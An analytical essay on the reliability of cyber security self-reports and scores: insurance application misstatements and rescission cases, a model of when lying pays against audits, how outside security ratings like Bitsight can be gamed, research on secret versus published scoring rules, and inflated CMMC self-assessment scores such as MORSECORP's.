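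The person who signs the form may not know whether its answers are accurate. A chief executive often signs it, while the people who know the answers work in IT or for an outside contractor. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) offers some evidence that managers' impressions can be inaccurate. A large majority of respondents felt at least somewhat protected against the listed attacks, yet 23% had suffered an incident in the past year and 37% said their organization had never had a security audit of any kind. An incident doesn't prove that a company was badly protected, but a manager who has never seen an audit has little basis for signing a statement about the company's controls.

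A larger survey found a similar pattern, though a security vendor, RSA, paid for it. It covered 2,551 security and technology leaders at organizations with at least 2,500 employees. Hinton (2026) reports in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* that 49% of those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organization reported an incident involving one, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA acknowledges that companies may have become confident because they invested after an incident. It's also possible that companies notice more incidents when they watch their agents closely.

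None of these figures measures how often application answers are false. The vendor surveys cover confidence and spending, and Panda and colleagues report insurers' worries about compliance without giving a rate. Insurers mostly check answers after a claim, so they miss many false answers from policyholders that never make one. To estimate the rate, an insurer would have to audit a random sample of all its policyholders.

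### Security questionnaires for suppliers

Large customers send similar questionnaires to their suppliers. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish software companies, found that a questionnaire may supplement an auditor's report or replace one that the supplier can't provide. It describes the questionnaires as generic and aimed more at compliance than at security. One participant's firm took them seriously enough to ask the customer what unclear questions meant, but a firm with less time would presumably guess.

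Questionnaire answers tend to be favourable. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) drew on past assessments of business partners to build realistic test cases for language models that grade such answers. The partners generally described their security positively while admitting some limitations. In one test case, the question is whether a secure configuration process exists for all systems, and the answer is that one does, based on a well-known framework. This answer mostly repeats the question and doesn't show whether anyone looked at any systems before writing it. A supplier that lets a language model draft answers from its written policies risks producing more answers like this, because policies describe what ought to be in place.

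The customer also has a weaker remedy than an insurer, which can refuse to pay a claim. The customer can end the contract or sue over a false statement, but by then its data may already be gone.

### Travelers and Cottage Health

*Rescission* cancels an insurance policy from its start because the application was false. In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy, alleging that the policyholder had misrepresented its use of multifactor authentication. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) describes the filing as possibly one of the first of its kind. The policyholder, International Control Services (ICS), was an electronics manufacturer with 150 employees. Its $1 million policy took effect on April 4, and it suffered a ransomware attack in May.

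ICS had answered "yes" on the application when asked whether it required multifactor authentication "for administrative or privileged access". It had also submitted an *attestation*, a signed statement that a control is in place, which covered administrators' access to "endpoints/servers". Travelers investigated the attack and concluded that ICS had used multifactor authentication only on its firewall, not on the servers that the attackers reached. Travelers said it would never have issued the policy had it known. It had some reason to care about this answer, because hackers had got into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, and ICS had told Travelers that it had since improved its security.

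The law firm Taft set out possible defences for ICS in *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. The question on the application didn't mention servers, and although the attestation did, a password plus a security badge for the server room would also count as two factors. The badge argument looks weak against an attack that came in over the network. Taft's point about the signature is more serious. Illinois law lets an insurer void a policy over a false answer that materially affected its decision, even if the applicant didn't intend to deceive. But the signer of the ICS forms certified the answers only to the best of their "knowledge and belief". Taft argues that this wording would have required Travelers to prove that the signer knew the answers were false, and a company president may well not know how each server is protected.

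In late August, seven weeks after the lawsuit began, the two sides agreed to rescind the policy and pay their own legal costs, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. ICS gave up all cover for past, present and future claims. The case shows a good deal about how much pressure an insurer can apply after a loss, but it doesn't show which side was right, because no court decided the question.

In an earlier lawsuit, an insurer tried to hold its policyholder to a stricter standard. Cottage Health, which operated a hospital network, suffered a breach in 2013 that exposed thousands of patients' medical records, and it paid $4.125 million to settle a class action the next year. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, then sued to avoid covering the loss. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington who represent policyholders, Columbia alleged that Cottage had falsely claimed to replace factory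 default settings, to check and maintain security patches regularly, and to exercise a certain level of diligence over an outside vendor's safeguards. Columbia argued that a negligent misstatement was enough to void the policy.

Columbia also relied on an exclusion for losses caused by a failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application. Such a clause turns each answer into a promise for the whole policy period. A hospital that described its patching accurately when it signed could still lose its cover if it fell behind six months later.

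### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

The insurer of Hamilton, Ontario, used a policy exclusion to deny the city's claim for a ransomware attack in February 2024, because the city had not fully deployed multifactor authentication. An outside reviewer brought in by the city agreed that the denial was consistent with the policy, according to CP24 (2025). The denied claim was for $5 million, CHCH reports. The 18.3 million Canadian dollars that headlines gave as the cost to taxpayers was the total cost of the recovery.

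Hamilton's policy excluded losses where the absence of multifactor authentication was the root cause, the Hamilton Independent explains, so the insurer could deny the claim over partial deployment without showing that the city had lied. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes the city as having assumed it had the controls its insurance required. An exclusion like Hamilton's is easier to enforce than rescission but narrower. The insurer needed a link between the missing control and the loss, whereas rescission voids the whole policy, including cover for losses unrelated to the false answer.

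Insurers still win rescission cases outside cyber insurance. In 2025, an Illinois court found grounds to rescind a policy because the telecommunications company Call One had not disclosed a City of Chicago audit on its renewal application. Call One argued that it had never admitted wrongdoing over the audit, but the court held that it should have reported the audit anyway, according to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025). The case suggests that copying last year's answers onto a renewal form can be dangerous.

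Unclear wording can also hurt the insurer. In February 2026, a federal court in Texas refused to let an insurer cap a ransomware payout at $250,000 because the insurer had not drafted the limit clearly enough. National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Slice Up CiCi’s Cyber Extortion Coverage* (2026) describes cyber insurance as rarely litigated. The ruling concerned the policy, not the application, but a policyholder in ICS's position could make a similar argument about a badly worded question.

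### When a false answer pays

Panda and colleagues modelled this as a game between policyholders and an insurer. Only some policyholders have invested in a security control, and the insurer can't tell which. Each policyholder decides whether to claim a discount for the control, and the insurer grants it without checking. If a breach follows, the insurer decides whether to audit. An audit costs the insurer money and changes the outcome only if it shows that the policyholder falsely claimed the discount. The insurer can then refuse to pay, leaving the policyholder to bear the whole loss.

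The decision to lie is easiest to follow if the policyholder cares only about its average outcome. Let $d$ be the discount, $\beta$ the probability of a breach, $l$ the loss from a breach, and $\theta$ the probability that the insurer audits after a breach. A false claim gains $d$ for certain and loses $l$ with probability $\beta\theta$, so it pays unless

$$\theta \geq \frac{d}{\beta l}$$

With a discount of $5,000, a 5% chance of a breach and a loss of $500,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%. If the insurer audits only 10% of breaches, the lie saves $5,000 and costs an average of $2,500. In the full model, policyholders dislike risk, which lowers the threshold, because a company that could go bankrupt over an unpaid claim will not lie if it would only break even on average.

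The threshold can be higher for smaller policies. The information firm in the California filing could save about $900. Panda and colleagues put the yearly chance of a breach for such firms at about 1.5% and the median loss at $170,000. Together, these figures give a threshold of roughly 35%.

If an audit costs $a$ and a share $q$ of the audited claims are false, an audit saves the insurer $ql$ on average, so it pays only if $q > a/l$. With a $25,000 audit and a $500,000 loss, more than 5% of the breached companies that took the discount must have lied for auditing to be worthwhile. If every applicant were honest, the insurer would stop auditing to save money, and lying would become profitable again. Widespread lying would make audits worthwhile, which would make lying risky. In equilibrium, the insurer audits 20% of the breaches, and 5% of the breached companies that took the discount have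 lied.

To see how many liars that means, suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, of whom 800 have the control and 200 don't. Suppose also that the control cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 1%, an 80% reduction like the one that Panda and colleagues assume for firewalls. The 800 protected companies then produce eight breaches a year. Quoted prices for a security audit ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, which gives these results:

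| Loss from a breach | Cost of an audit | Share of false claims at which audits start to pay | Companies that lie, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5,000 | 1% | about 2 |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | 5% | about 8 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 40 |
| $170,000 | $100,000 | 59% | 200 |

In the bottom row, the insurer never audits, because even if all 200 unprotected companies lied, they would account for only 10 of the 18 breaches, or 56%. (The original model uses the share of liars among all companies that take the discount. The table counts them among breached companies, where they are more common.)

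In this model, the number of liars depends on the cost of an audit relative to the loss. A larger discount leads the insurer to audit more often but doesn't change the number of liars, as long as audits can still deter them. The table therefore omits the discount.

Real audits may cost less than the quoted prices suggest. After a serious breach, specialists are already examining the company's systems, and Nurse and colleagues report that insurers use the claims process to compare statements on the form with what the company did. Checking one answer about multifactor authentication then may cost very little, which would put many large claims near the top of the table.

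But the threat deters only applicants who know about it. In 2019, Panda and colleagues knew of a single case in which an insurer had refused cover for this reason. They inferred that most insurers never audited, though they noted that other disputes might have ended in private settlements. The Travelers case has since made the risk better known, at least among brokers and lawyers. A small company that has never heard of a refused claim may still act as if it will never be audited. The threat also doesn't deter a chief executive who gives a false answer believing it to be true.

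### Honest mistakes

Policyholders' lawyers call the practice "post-loss underwriting". As Inside Privacy describes it, the insurer waits for a loss and then searches the application for inaccurate answers, including innocent ones and ones unrelated to the loss. On this view, the insurer has little reason to write clear questions or check the answers at the start, because it can collect premiums from every company that made a mistake and review the answers only when it might have to pay.

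Courts sometimes let an insurer void a policy over a wrong answer. In a dispute over home insurance in Arkansas, a federal appeals court let Hiscox do so because the owner had wrongly denied a recent foreclosure. Under the policy's wording, it didn't matter whether she knew the answer was false or whether the insurer would have cared, according to Carlton Fields' *Eighth Circuit Rules That Concealment or Fraud Provision Can Bar Coverage*. Similar wording in a cyber policy could let an insurer void it because a company forgot about a server when it answered the questionnaire.

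Insurers have a good argument that audits cost too much. Even the cheapest audit in the quoted range, at $5,000, would cost more than the $3,630 premium in the California example, and most audited companies would never make a claim. Insurers also point out that they priced the policy on the answers, and Travelers said it would have refused to insure ICS had it known the true answers. If insurers paid claims despite false answers, companies that had bought the controls would subsidize companies that had only reported having them.

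They can also argue that refusals are uncommon. In one global study cited by the Geneva Association, 92% of the potentially covered losses that policyholders reported fell within their cyber cover. For comparison, British insurers paid more than 90% of motor claims and around 70% of home claims. The 92% figure is reassuring about cyber insurance in general, but it doesn't settle the complaint, because the companies with wrong answers could be heavily concentrated in the other 8%. It also doesn't separate honest mistakes from lies or from losses the policy never covered.

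Inside Privacy suggests that policyholders negotiate terms that allow rescission only for intentional misrepresentation of material facts. That would protect honest companies, but it would also reward a chief executive who avoids questioning the IT department closely. A rule that also covers careless answers gives the signer a reason to check them, though it sometimes punishes a company that checked and missed something.

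Severe penalties are hard to avoid as long as insurers check answers only after a loss. In the worked example, a company that lies has a 1% chance of being caught in any year, because a breach has to happen (5%) and the insurer then has to audit (20%). To deter a lie worth $5,000, the penalty has to be 100 times as large, or $500,000, which is the size of the unpaid claim. A company that answered the same question wrongly by mistake also loses $500,000.

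## Security ratings from outside scans, and whether to publish the scoring rule

A *security rating* scores an organization's cyber security from what anyone can observe from outside. The rater doesn't need the organization's cooperation, and a false "yes" on a form can't improve the rating. But the organization still controls the machines that the rater scans, and it can change what they show without making them safer.

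### How a rater produces a daily score

Bitsight's *Ratings methodology* (2024) explains how one large rater scores companies. Bitsight gives each company a daily score on a scale from 250 to 900, although in practice scores run from 300 to 820. About half of companies score at least 740, the threshold for the "advanced" category. Bitsight publishes the weights of the main inputs. The last two columns below give hypothetical examples of how a company could respond to each input.

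| What the rater grades | Share of rating | A change that lowers risk | A change that may only move the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that attackers control a machine | 27% | Remove the infection and close the way in | Send guest traffic through addresses registered to someone else |
| Speed of fixing known vulnerabilities | 20% | Patch every affected server sooner | Patch only the servers visible from outside |
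| Encryption settings | 15% | Turn off obsolete protocols | Block the scanner |
| Open ports (channels through which a server accepts connections) | 10% | Shut down services that nobody needs | Persuade the rater that the server belongs to another company |
| Software on employees' computers | 3% | Update it | Hide the version number |

The rater first collects observations through scans like those that insurers use and through sensors that detect spam, malware and other signs of an infected machine. A company can interfere with both. Bitsight grades software as neutral if it can't identify the version, and under its guidance on employees' computers, there is no penalty for deliberately hiding the operating system's version. Hiding the version makes an attacker's work slightly harder, but old software remains just as vulnerable.

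Some firewalls block the scans. If the rater has too little data on a company's encryption settings, it assigns a default grade in the middle of the scale, which helps careless companies and hurts careful ones. The exact formula is secret, but if the rating were a simple weighted sum over the 520 points between 300 and 820, with encryption settings weighted at 15%, moving from the worst encryption grade to the middle would add 0.15 × 0.5 × 520 = 39 points. A company at 705 could then become "advanced" without fixing anything. Bitsight partly guards against this for encryption certificates, a separate input worth 10%, by keeping a company's last grade for up to 400 days if it temporarily can't collect data.

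For open ports, unpatched vulnerabilities and unsupported systems, which together make up about a third of the rating, a company gets credit when the rater finds nothing. This is usually sensible, because a company with nothing exposed gives attackers less to target. But the rater can't always tell a company with no problems from one whose problems it can't see.

Next, the rater has to work out which internet addresses belong to which company. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 study of breach prediction by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, shows why this is difficult. They looked up addresses in the public registries that record who holds each block of addresses. This worked well for the software company Evernote, which had 520 addresses in its own name. But when hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, its address was registered to Linode, a cloud hosting company, so they judged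 the city by Linode's whole network, including other customers' machines. They kept such cases because dropping them would have left too few incidents to study.

A company in Mansfield's position has good reason to dispute its rating. But a company can also use a dispute to game its rating, for example by persuading the rater that a neglected server belongs to a former subsidiary when it doesn't. Even truthful disputes probably raise ratings on average, because companies will report bad servers wrongly attributed to them but have little reason to mention their own bad servers that the rater missed.

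The rater then weighs the findings. Bitsight turns them into letter grades by comparing companies with each other, after adjusting for number of employees. An A means the top 10% and an F the bottom 20%. If a company's competitors all tidy up their visible settings, its grade falls even though its security hasn't changed, so gaming by some companies puts pressure on the rest.

Ranking also means some real improvements barely raise a company's rating. Infections are rare, so the first few drop a company below many others, and later ones lower its rank less. A company that cuts its infections from 40 to 30 may gain almost nothing. The rater also limits the penalty for obsolete encryption protocols, so a company that uses four of them may get no credit for turning off one.

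A more basic problem is that many of the findings are only symptoms. Liu and colleagues measured configuration errors because a company that leaves them in place probably lacks the policies and tools to catch more serious ones, but they point out that the errors weren't necessarily vulnerabilities themselves. As with tests of response plans, fixing the visible errors on a consultant's list doesn't make a careless company careful.

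Finally, most configuration findings stop counting after 60 days and infections after 180, according to Bitsight. A company can also request a new scan to show that it has fixed something. Prompt updates reward companies that fix problems, but they also make it easy to time fixes for when the rating matters. A company whose insurance renews in June could clean up its visible systems in March and neglect them again in July.

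There is little direct evidence that companies deliberately game these ratings. The rater's published rules show how a company could do it, and the studies below test how well ratings work, but neither shows how many companies exploit the rules.

### Whether ratings predict breaches

Liu and colleagues collected 258 features of organizations' networks, all visible from outside, and trained a model on more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. The model flagged 90% of the organizations that later had an incident and 10% of those that didn't. Two of the researchers were affiliated with the company QuadMetrics.

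Despite those impressive figures, most flagged companies won't be breached when incidents are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 companies have an incident in a year. The model would flag 90 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900 companies, so only one flagged company in 12 would have an incident, compared with about one unflagged company in 900. An insurer could use that difference to set prices, but a customer that dropped every flagged supplier would mostly drop suppliers that wouldn't have had an incident that year.

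The incidents also included many website defacements and traffic-flooding attacks, which may be easier to predict from outside than a theft using a stolen password. And the organizations didn't know about the study, so the 90% figure describes signals that nobody had adjusted to suit this model.

Newer studies use commercial ratings, and most come from firms with a stake in the results. Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, compared Bitsight data with its clients' cyber claims and incident notifications from 2018 to 2021. The study, which Bitsight hosts on its website, reported statistically significant correlations between incidents and both the overall rating and 13 of its inputs. Claims are better evidence than press reports of breaches, but Marsh McLennan and Bitsight had also agreed to do joint research, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners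 with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity*. In *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets*, the data company IHS Markit tested the same ratings against breaches and reported that they had predictive power, but it was also presenting investment products built on those ratings.

The most independent of the newer studies is probably one by the academics Sung Choi and M. Eric Johnson. They found that hospitals with low ratings were more likely to suffer a breach, as Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings* reports. Bitsight supplied the ratings, but the breach records came from the US health department.

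Taken together, these studies make it fairly likely that ratings carry some information about risk. They are less helpful on gaming, because a correlation across thousands of companies can survive even if a minority game their scores. An insurer could test this with its own records by comparing companies that have the same rating at renewal. If companies whose ratings jumped in the previous two months have more claims than companies whose ratings were high all year, some of the jumps were probably cosmetic. (Some could also be genuine repairs at companies that had been careless for years.)

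The economic case for security ratings depends on their accuracy. *The Impact of Information Security Ratings on Vendor Competition* (Zhou and Johnson, 2009) models two service providers that choose how much to spend on security. Ratings let customers know each provider's security from the start instead of finding out later. In the model, ratings sometimes hurt even the more secure provider, but they always make society as a whole better off. However, the model assumes that a rating reveals how secure a provider is, so a provider can get a better one only by making itself harder to breach. The result doesn't cover ratings that providers can raise in cheaper ways.

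### Four raters, one university

Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, asked ten companies to rate their own employer, the University at Albany. Four agreed, and the researchers converted the results to percentages by dividing each score by the highest possible one:

| Rater | Score | As a percentage | The rater's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 of 850 | 57% | High risk |
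| Bitsight | 540–570 of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of the education sector |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of the education sector |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | 80% | B |

The percentages are hard to compare. Bitsight's scale starts at 250, so a score of 540 to 570 is only 45% to 49% of the way up. The readings are more useful, and three of the four raters agreed that the university was a poor risk. ComplyScore's grade was preliminary, and the company normally relies on a questionnaire and focuses on management and compliance.

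The raters disagreed more about the details. Keskin and colleagues report that Bitsight considered botnet infections highly likely, while ComplyScore gave the university 100 out of 100 for having no infections in the past 12 months. Bitsight also reported out-of-date encryption certificates, but RiskRecon scored the university's web encryption at 8.6 out of 10, above the industry average.

This was a pilot study of one organization, so it can't show how often raters disagree. In a commercial comparison by CyberCompare, several vendors scanned the same test domain, and their findings also differed significantly.

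When raters disagree, a company can easily make itself look better by showing customers its highest rating. Disagreement can also make gaming harder. If an insurer, a bank and a big customer each use a different rater, a trick that exploits one rater's default grade may not improve the other two scores, while a real repair should help with all three.

### Rights that teach companies the rule

*Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, recommends that raters explain their methods and let any organization see its own rating and the data behind changes in it. Organizations should be able to challenge a rating and submit corrections, whether or not they are customers. Raters should also give customers reasonable notice before changing a model and explain how the change may affect existing ratings. The principles'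 44 supporters include raters such as Bitsight, FICO, RiskRecon and SecurityScorecard, as well as large companies that other firms might want to rate, such as Goldman Sachs and Home Depot.

The Mansfield case shows why rated organizations need these rights. A city can't point out that most of the addresses in its rating belong to someone else's customers unless it can see which addresses the rating covers. But each right also helps a company that wants to game its score. Access to the data shows it which findings matter, a series of disputes shows it which explanations the rater accepts, and advance notice gives it time to prepare for the new model.

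Withholding these details would probably not keep the scoring rule secret for long. New findings affect a Bitsight rating within 24 to 48 hours after Bitsight observes them. A company can close one port, leave everything else alone, and see whether its grade changes. Rounding ratings down to the nearest 10 points hides small effects, but the grades for individual inputs give more detail.

An adviser with 50 clients can learn faster, because it sees 50 sets of findings and scores. Sometimes the rater is also the adviser. When Keskin and colleagues gathered their four reports, they also received hypothetical "after" scores showing how much the university's rating would rise if it followed the raters' recommendations. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers in Germany tried to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit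 bureau, by asking the public to donate their records.

So a rater that refuses to publish its rule should still expect companies to have a rough idea of it. Theorists have studied how well a scoring rule works when those being scored know it only roughly.

### What a secret rule costs the assessor

Ghalme and colleagues consider an assessor that designs its rule to withstand gaming, as in the basic model, and then keeps it secret. Applicants look at other applicants' signals and results, form a guess about the rule, and respond to the guess. If the real rule is $f$ and the guess is $\hat f$, the *price of opacity* is the extra error that secrecy causes:

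$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

In the earlier example, honest scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and firms at 0.6 or above were sound. Any firm could raise its score by up to 0.25, so a public pass mark of 0.85 made every decision correct. Suppose the mark is still 0.85 but is secret, and firms believe it is 0.80. Sound firms between 0.60 and 0.80 raise their scores only to 0.80 and fail. Firms between 0.80 and 0.85 also fail, because they think they already pass and leave their scores alone. This 0.05 error leads the assessor to wrongly reject a quarter of all firms.

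| Real mark | Mark that firms expect | Sound firms that fail, as a share of all firms | Unsound firms that pass, as a share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 (public) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 (public) | 0 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 | 20% |

Secrecy helps in the last two rows. Ghalme and colleagues proved that whenever secrecy changes an applicant's result, it turns a pass under the public rule into a fail. This hurts an assessor that has already raised its pass mark to allow for gaming, because the extra failures are sound firms, but it helps one that left its mark at 0.60, because the extra failures are unsound firms that would have gamed their way in.

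They also found that secrecy must increase error if it changes enough applicants' results. Let $e$ be the error rate of the public rule and $E$ the share of applicants whose result changes when the rule is secret. Secrecy can correct at most a share $e$ of the decisions, so at least $E-e$ must go from right to wrong. Error therefore rises by at least $E-2e$, which is positive whenever $E$ is more than twice $e$. This means an assessor with an accurate public rule has the most to lose from hiding it. If the public rule makes many mistakes, the condition may not hold, and secrecy can even reduce error.

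To estimate how much accuracy a lender loses by keeping its scoring rule secret, Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform. The loss was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few other results, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. The experiment calculated the applicants' responses instead of observing them, and its lender wrongly assumed everyone knew the rule. A lender that could predict the applicants' guesses could design its rule to account for them.

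One applicant in the simulation would have been approved if she had applied honestly. But nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion about the rule, changed her application, and was refused too. A small company without an adviser is in much the same position, while a large company can pay someone who has seen hundreds of scores.

### Telling companies part of the rule

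An assessor can also publish some facts about its rule and keep the rest secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies an assessor that can withhold information but can't lie. The assessor can rule out some of the rules that applicants consider possible, as long as it doesn't rule out the real one.

In one of their examples, honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and applicants deserve to pass if theirs is at least 1.9. A pass is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per point. The best pass mark the assessor can publish is 2.0, but everyone with an honest score above 1.0 can reach it for less than a pass is worth. The assessor wrongly passes everyone between 1.0 and 1.9, so only 55% of its decisions are correct.

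Now suppose applicants think there is a 90% chance that the mark is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2.0, which is the real mark. Going to 2.0 adds 10 percentage points to their chance of passing, which is worth 0.1. An applicant who starts at 1.95 goes to 2.0 because it costs only 0.05. For one who starts at 1.5, going from 1.8 to 2.0 costs an extra 0.2, so the applicant stops at 1.8 and fails. Only deserving applicants reach 2.0, and every decision is correct.

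The assessor in this example does best by saying nothing, because applicants' doubts about the mark already lead them to the correct decisions. With slightly different beliefs, a partial announcement can help. Suppose applicants think the mark is 1.0 with a probability of 50%, 1.8 with 45% and 2.0 with 5%. Going to 2.0 is now worth only 0.05, so deserving applicants between 1.90 and 1.95 stay where they are and fail. If the assessor truthfully announces that the mark isn't 1.0, the probabilities of 1.8 and 2.0 become 90% and 10%, and every decision is correct again.

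An insurer or a rater probably couldn't make this work for long. Cohen and colleagues assume that all applicants share the same beliefs and that the assessor knows them. Even then, finding the best announcement is computationally hard in general, although they found efficient methods for some simple beliefs. More practically, the example depends on most applicants being wrong about the mark. Once a few score 1.8 and fail, they and their advisers know the mark is higher. The method suits a one-time decision much better than a score companies can check daily.

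### Secret rules that keep changing

Raters also revise their rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an assessor that learns from its mistakes as applicants arrive one at a time. If the assessor keeps its current rule secret, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule has $\gamma$ times the weight of the rule that followed it, with $\gamma$ a fraction.

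Secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with publishing each rule. That is a factor of 5 when $\gamma = 0.8$ and 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Intuitively, applicants with long memories keep responding to rules the assessor has already dropped, so the assessor takes longer to find out whether the new rule works. In other cases, the factor depends on how many starting profiles an applicant can disguise as the same one.

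These are worst-case results that rest on strong assumptions. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge every applicant correctly after the applicant responds to it, and that the assessor doesn't randomize its choices. An assessor that started with the perfect rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, whether or not the rule was secret. Secrecy leads to more mistakes while the assessor is still learning, so it matters most for a rater that revises its model often. The result supports the Chamber's principle of giving notice, at least when companies would otherwise prepare for an outdated model.

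### Which parts to publish

None of these results supports full secrecy for a score that companies see daily. Secrecy can protect a rule that does not account for gaming, but only while companies guess the rule badly, and daily scores help them guess better. Secrecy also tends to favour companies with advisers.

A rater can still disclose some kinds of information and not others. A company needs to see the findings about its own addresses to correct mistakes, but it doesn't need the exact formula. Publishing a signal's weight does little harm if the only practical way to improve the signal is to become safer, and it may direct spending to the right place. If companies can easily hide or block a signal, giving it a low weight is safer than keeping its weight secret, because a low weight still limits the reward for gaming after companies discover it.

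Bitsight already publishes its main weights and expiry dates but not the formula that combines them. Withholding the formula may slow down a company looking at its own score for the first time, but it probably does much less to stop an adviser who has watched hundreds of ratings change.

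## Compliance audits: self-assigned scores and auditors paid by the audited company

A compliance audit checks things that a scan from outside can't, such as whether a company trains its staff, reviews who has access to its files, and keeps sensitive drawings off personal laptops. In the cheapest kind of audit, the company assesses itself and reports the result. The US defence industry has used self-assessment for years. The Pentagon planned to bring in outside assessors but suspended the plan in July 2026, before the main part took effect.

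### How defence contractors score themselves

Since 2017, defence contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, have had to follow security standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. For eight years the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. (CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the Pentagon's program for checking that contractors meet the standards.)

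The standard has 110 requirements, and a contractor reports its compliance as a single number. It starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it hasn't met:

| Points lost | Number of requirements | What a gap could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Serious exploitation of the network, or theft of defence information |
| 3 | 14 | A specific and confined effect on security |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect |

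The remaining requirement is a written security plan that describes each system and how it meets the other requirements. It carries no points because, without a plan, there is nothing to assess and the contractor can't calculate a score. A contractor that meets only this requirement loses 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 = 313 points and scores −203.

Most requirements are scored all or nothing. A contractor loses as many points for a control that covers 99 of 100 laptops as for one that covers none. Multifactor authentication is one of two exceptions. A contractor loses five points if nobody uses it, but three if only remote and privileged users do. This scoring is more informative than the yes-or-no question on many insurance forms.

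Each requirement is weighted by the harm that failing to meet it could do, whereas an insurer that sets weights by predictive power alone may end up rewarding paperwork. But falsely claiming to meet a five-point requirement raises the score as much as meeting it does.

A contractor needs at least 88 points for a conditional pass, and it then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps, most of which must be one-point items. A contractor that scores 51 is 37 points short, so it has to fix at least eight requirements or falsely report that it has. Contractors enter their results in a Pentagon database, repeat the assessment every three years, and affirm every year that they still comply.

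A contractor also has some say in what its score covers. Many contractors set up a separate network for government information and assess only that network. This can improve security, because 20 laptops are easier to protect than 500. If engineers email drawings to colleagues outside the network, the score is still accurate for the 20 laptops but doesn't cover the computers that received the drawings.

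### MORSECORP's 104

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena about its security. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million and admitted these facts, which appear in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

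A company with a score of 104 has lost six points, while one with a score of −142 has lost 252 of the possible 313. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the consultant found MORSECORP had not implemented 78% of the required measures, or about 86 of the 110. It's hard to explain a gap that large by a generous reading of a few requirements.

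The admitted facts don't explain how the company arrived at 104. It had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it filed the score. It may have hurriedly scored itself from a plan it had just written, or someone may have made the number up. How it got the score matters less after July 2022, because the company then knew the consultant's result and still kept the old score in place for another 11 months.

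The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. A whistleblower did so here and received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. In cyber insurance, a false answer usually comes to light only after a breach. Here someone with a financial incentive brought the false score to court, and the Justice Department doesn't mention a breach in its account of the case. Even so, the settlement came four years after the false score.

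One settlement can't show how common inflated scores are. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten violated the standards, according to CSIS. But ten is a small sample, and missing just one of the 110 requirements counts as a violation. As with false answers on insurance forms, measuring the rate of inflated scores would require checking a random sample.

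### Higher scores and less confidence in them

In a 2026 survey of 302 US defense contractors, the average self-reported score was +51, up from +33 in the previous survey. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes the scores as an all-time high. Over the same period, the share of contractors confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. A vendor commissioned the survey, and companies that sell compliance help benefit when contractors worry about their scores.

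The figures have at least two possible explanations. Contractors may have inflated their scores as the Pentagon began to write them into contracts, and some may know it. Or they may have spent the year preparing for an outside assessment, fixed real gaps, and learned that the requirements are stricter than they had thought. A company can become more secure yet less sure of its score once it learns how much evidence an assessor wants. I expect both are happening, but the survey can't show the proportions.

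*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys released that week by the vendors CyberSheath and Kiteworks. The rising confidence in the headline is compatible with the falling figure of 65% if contractors feel readier for the program in general but doubt the score they filed.

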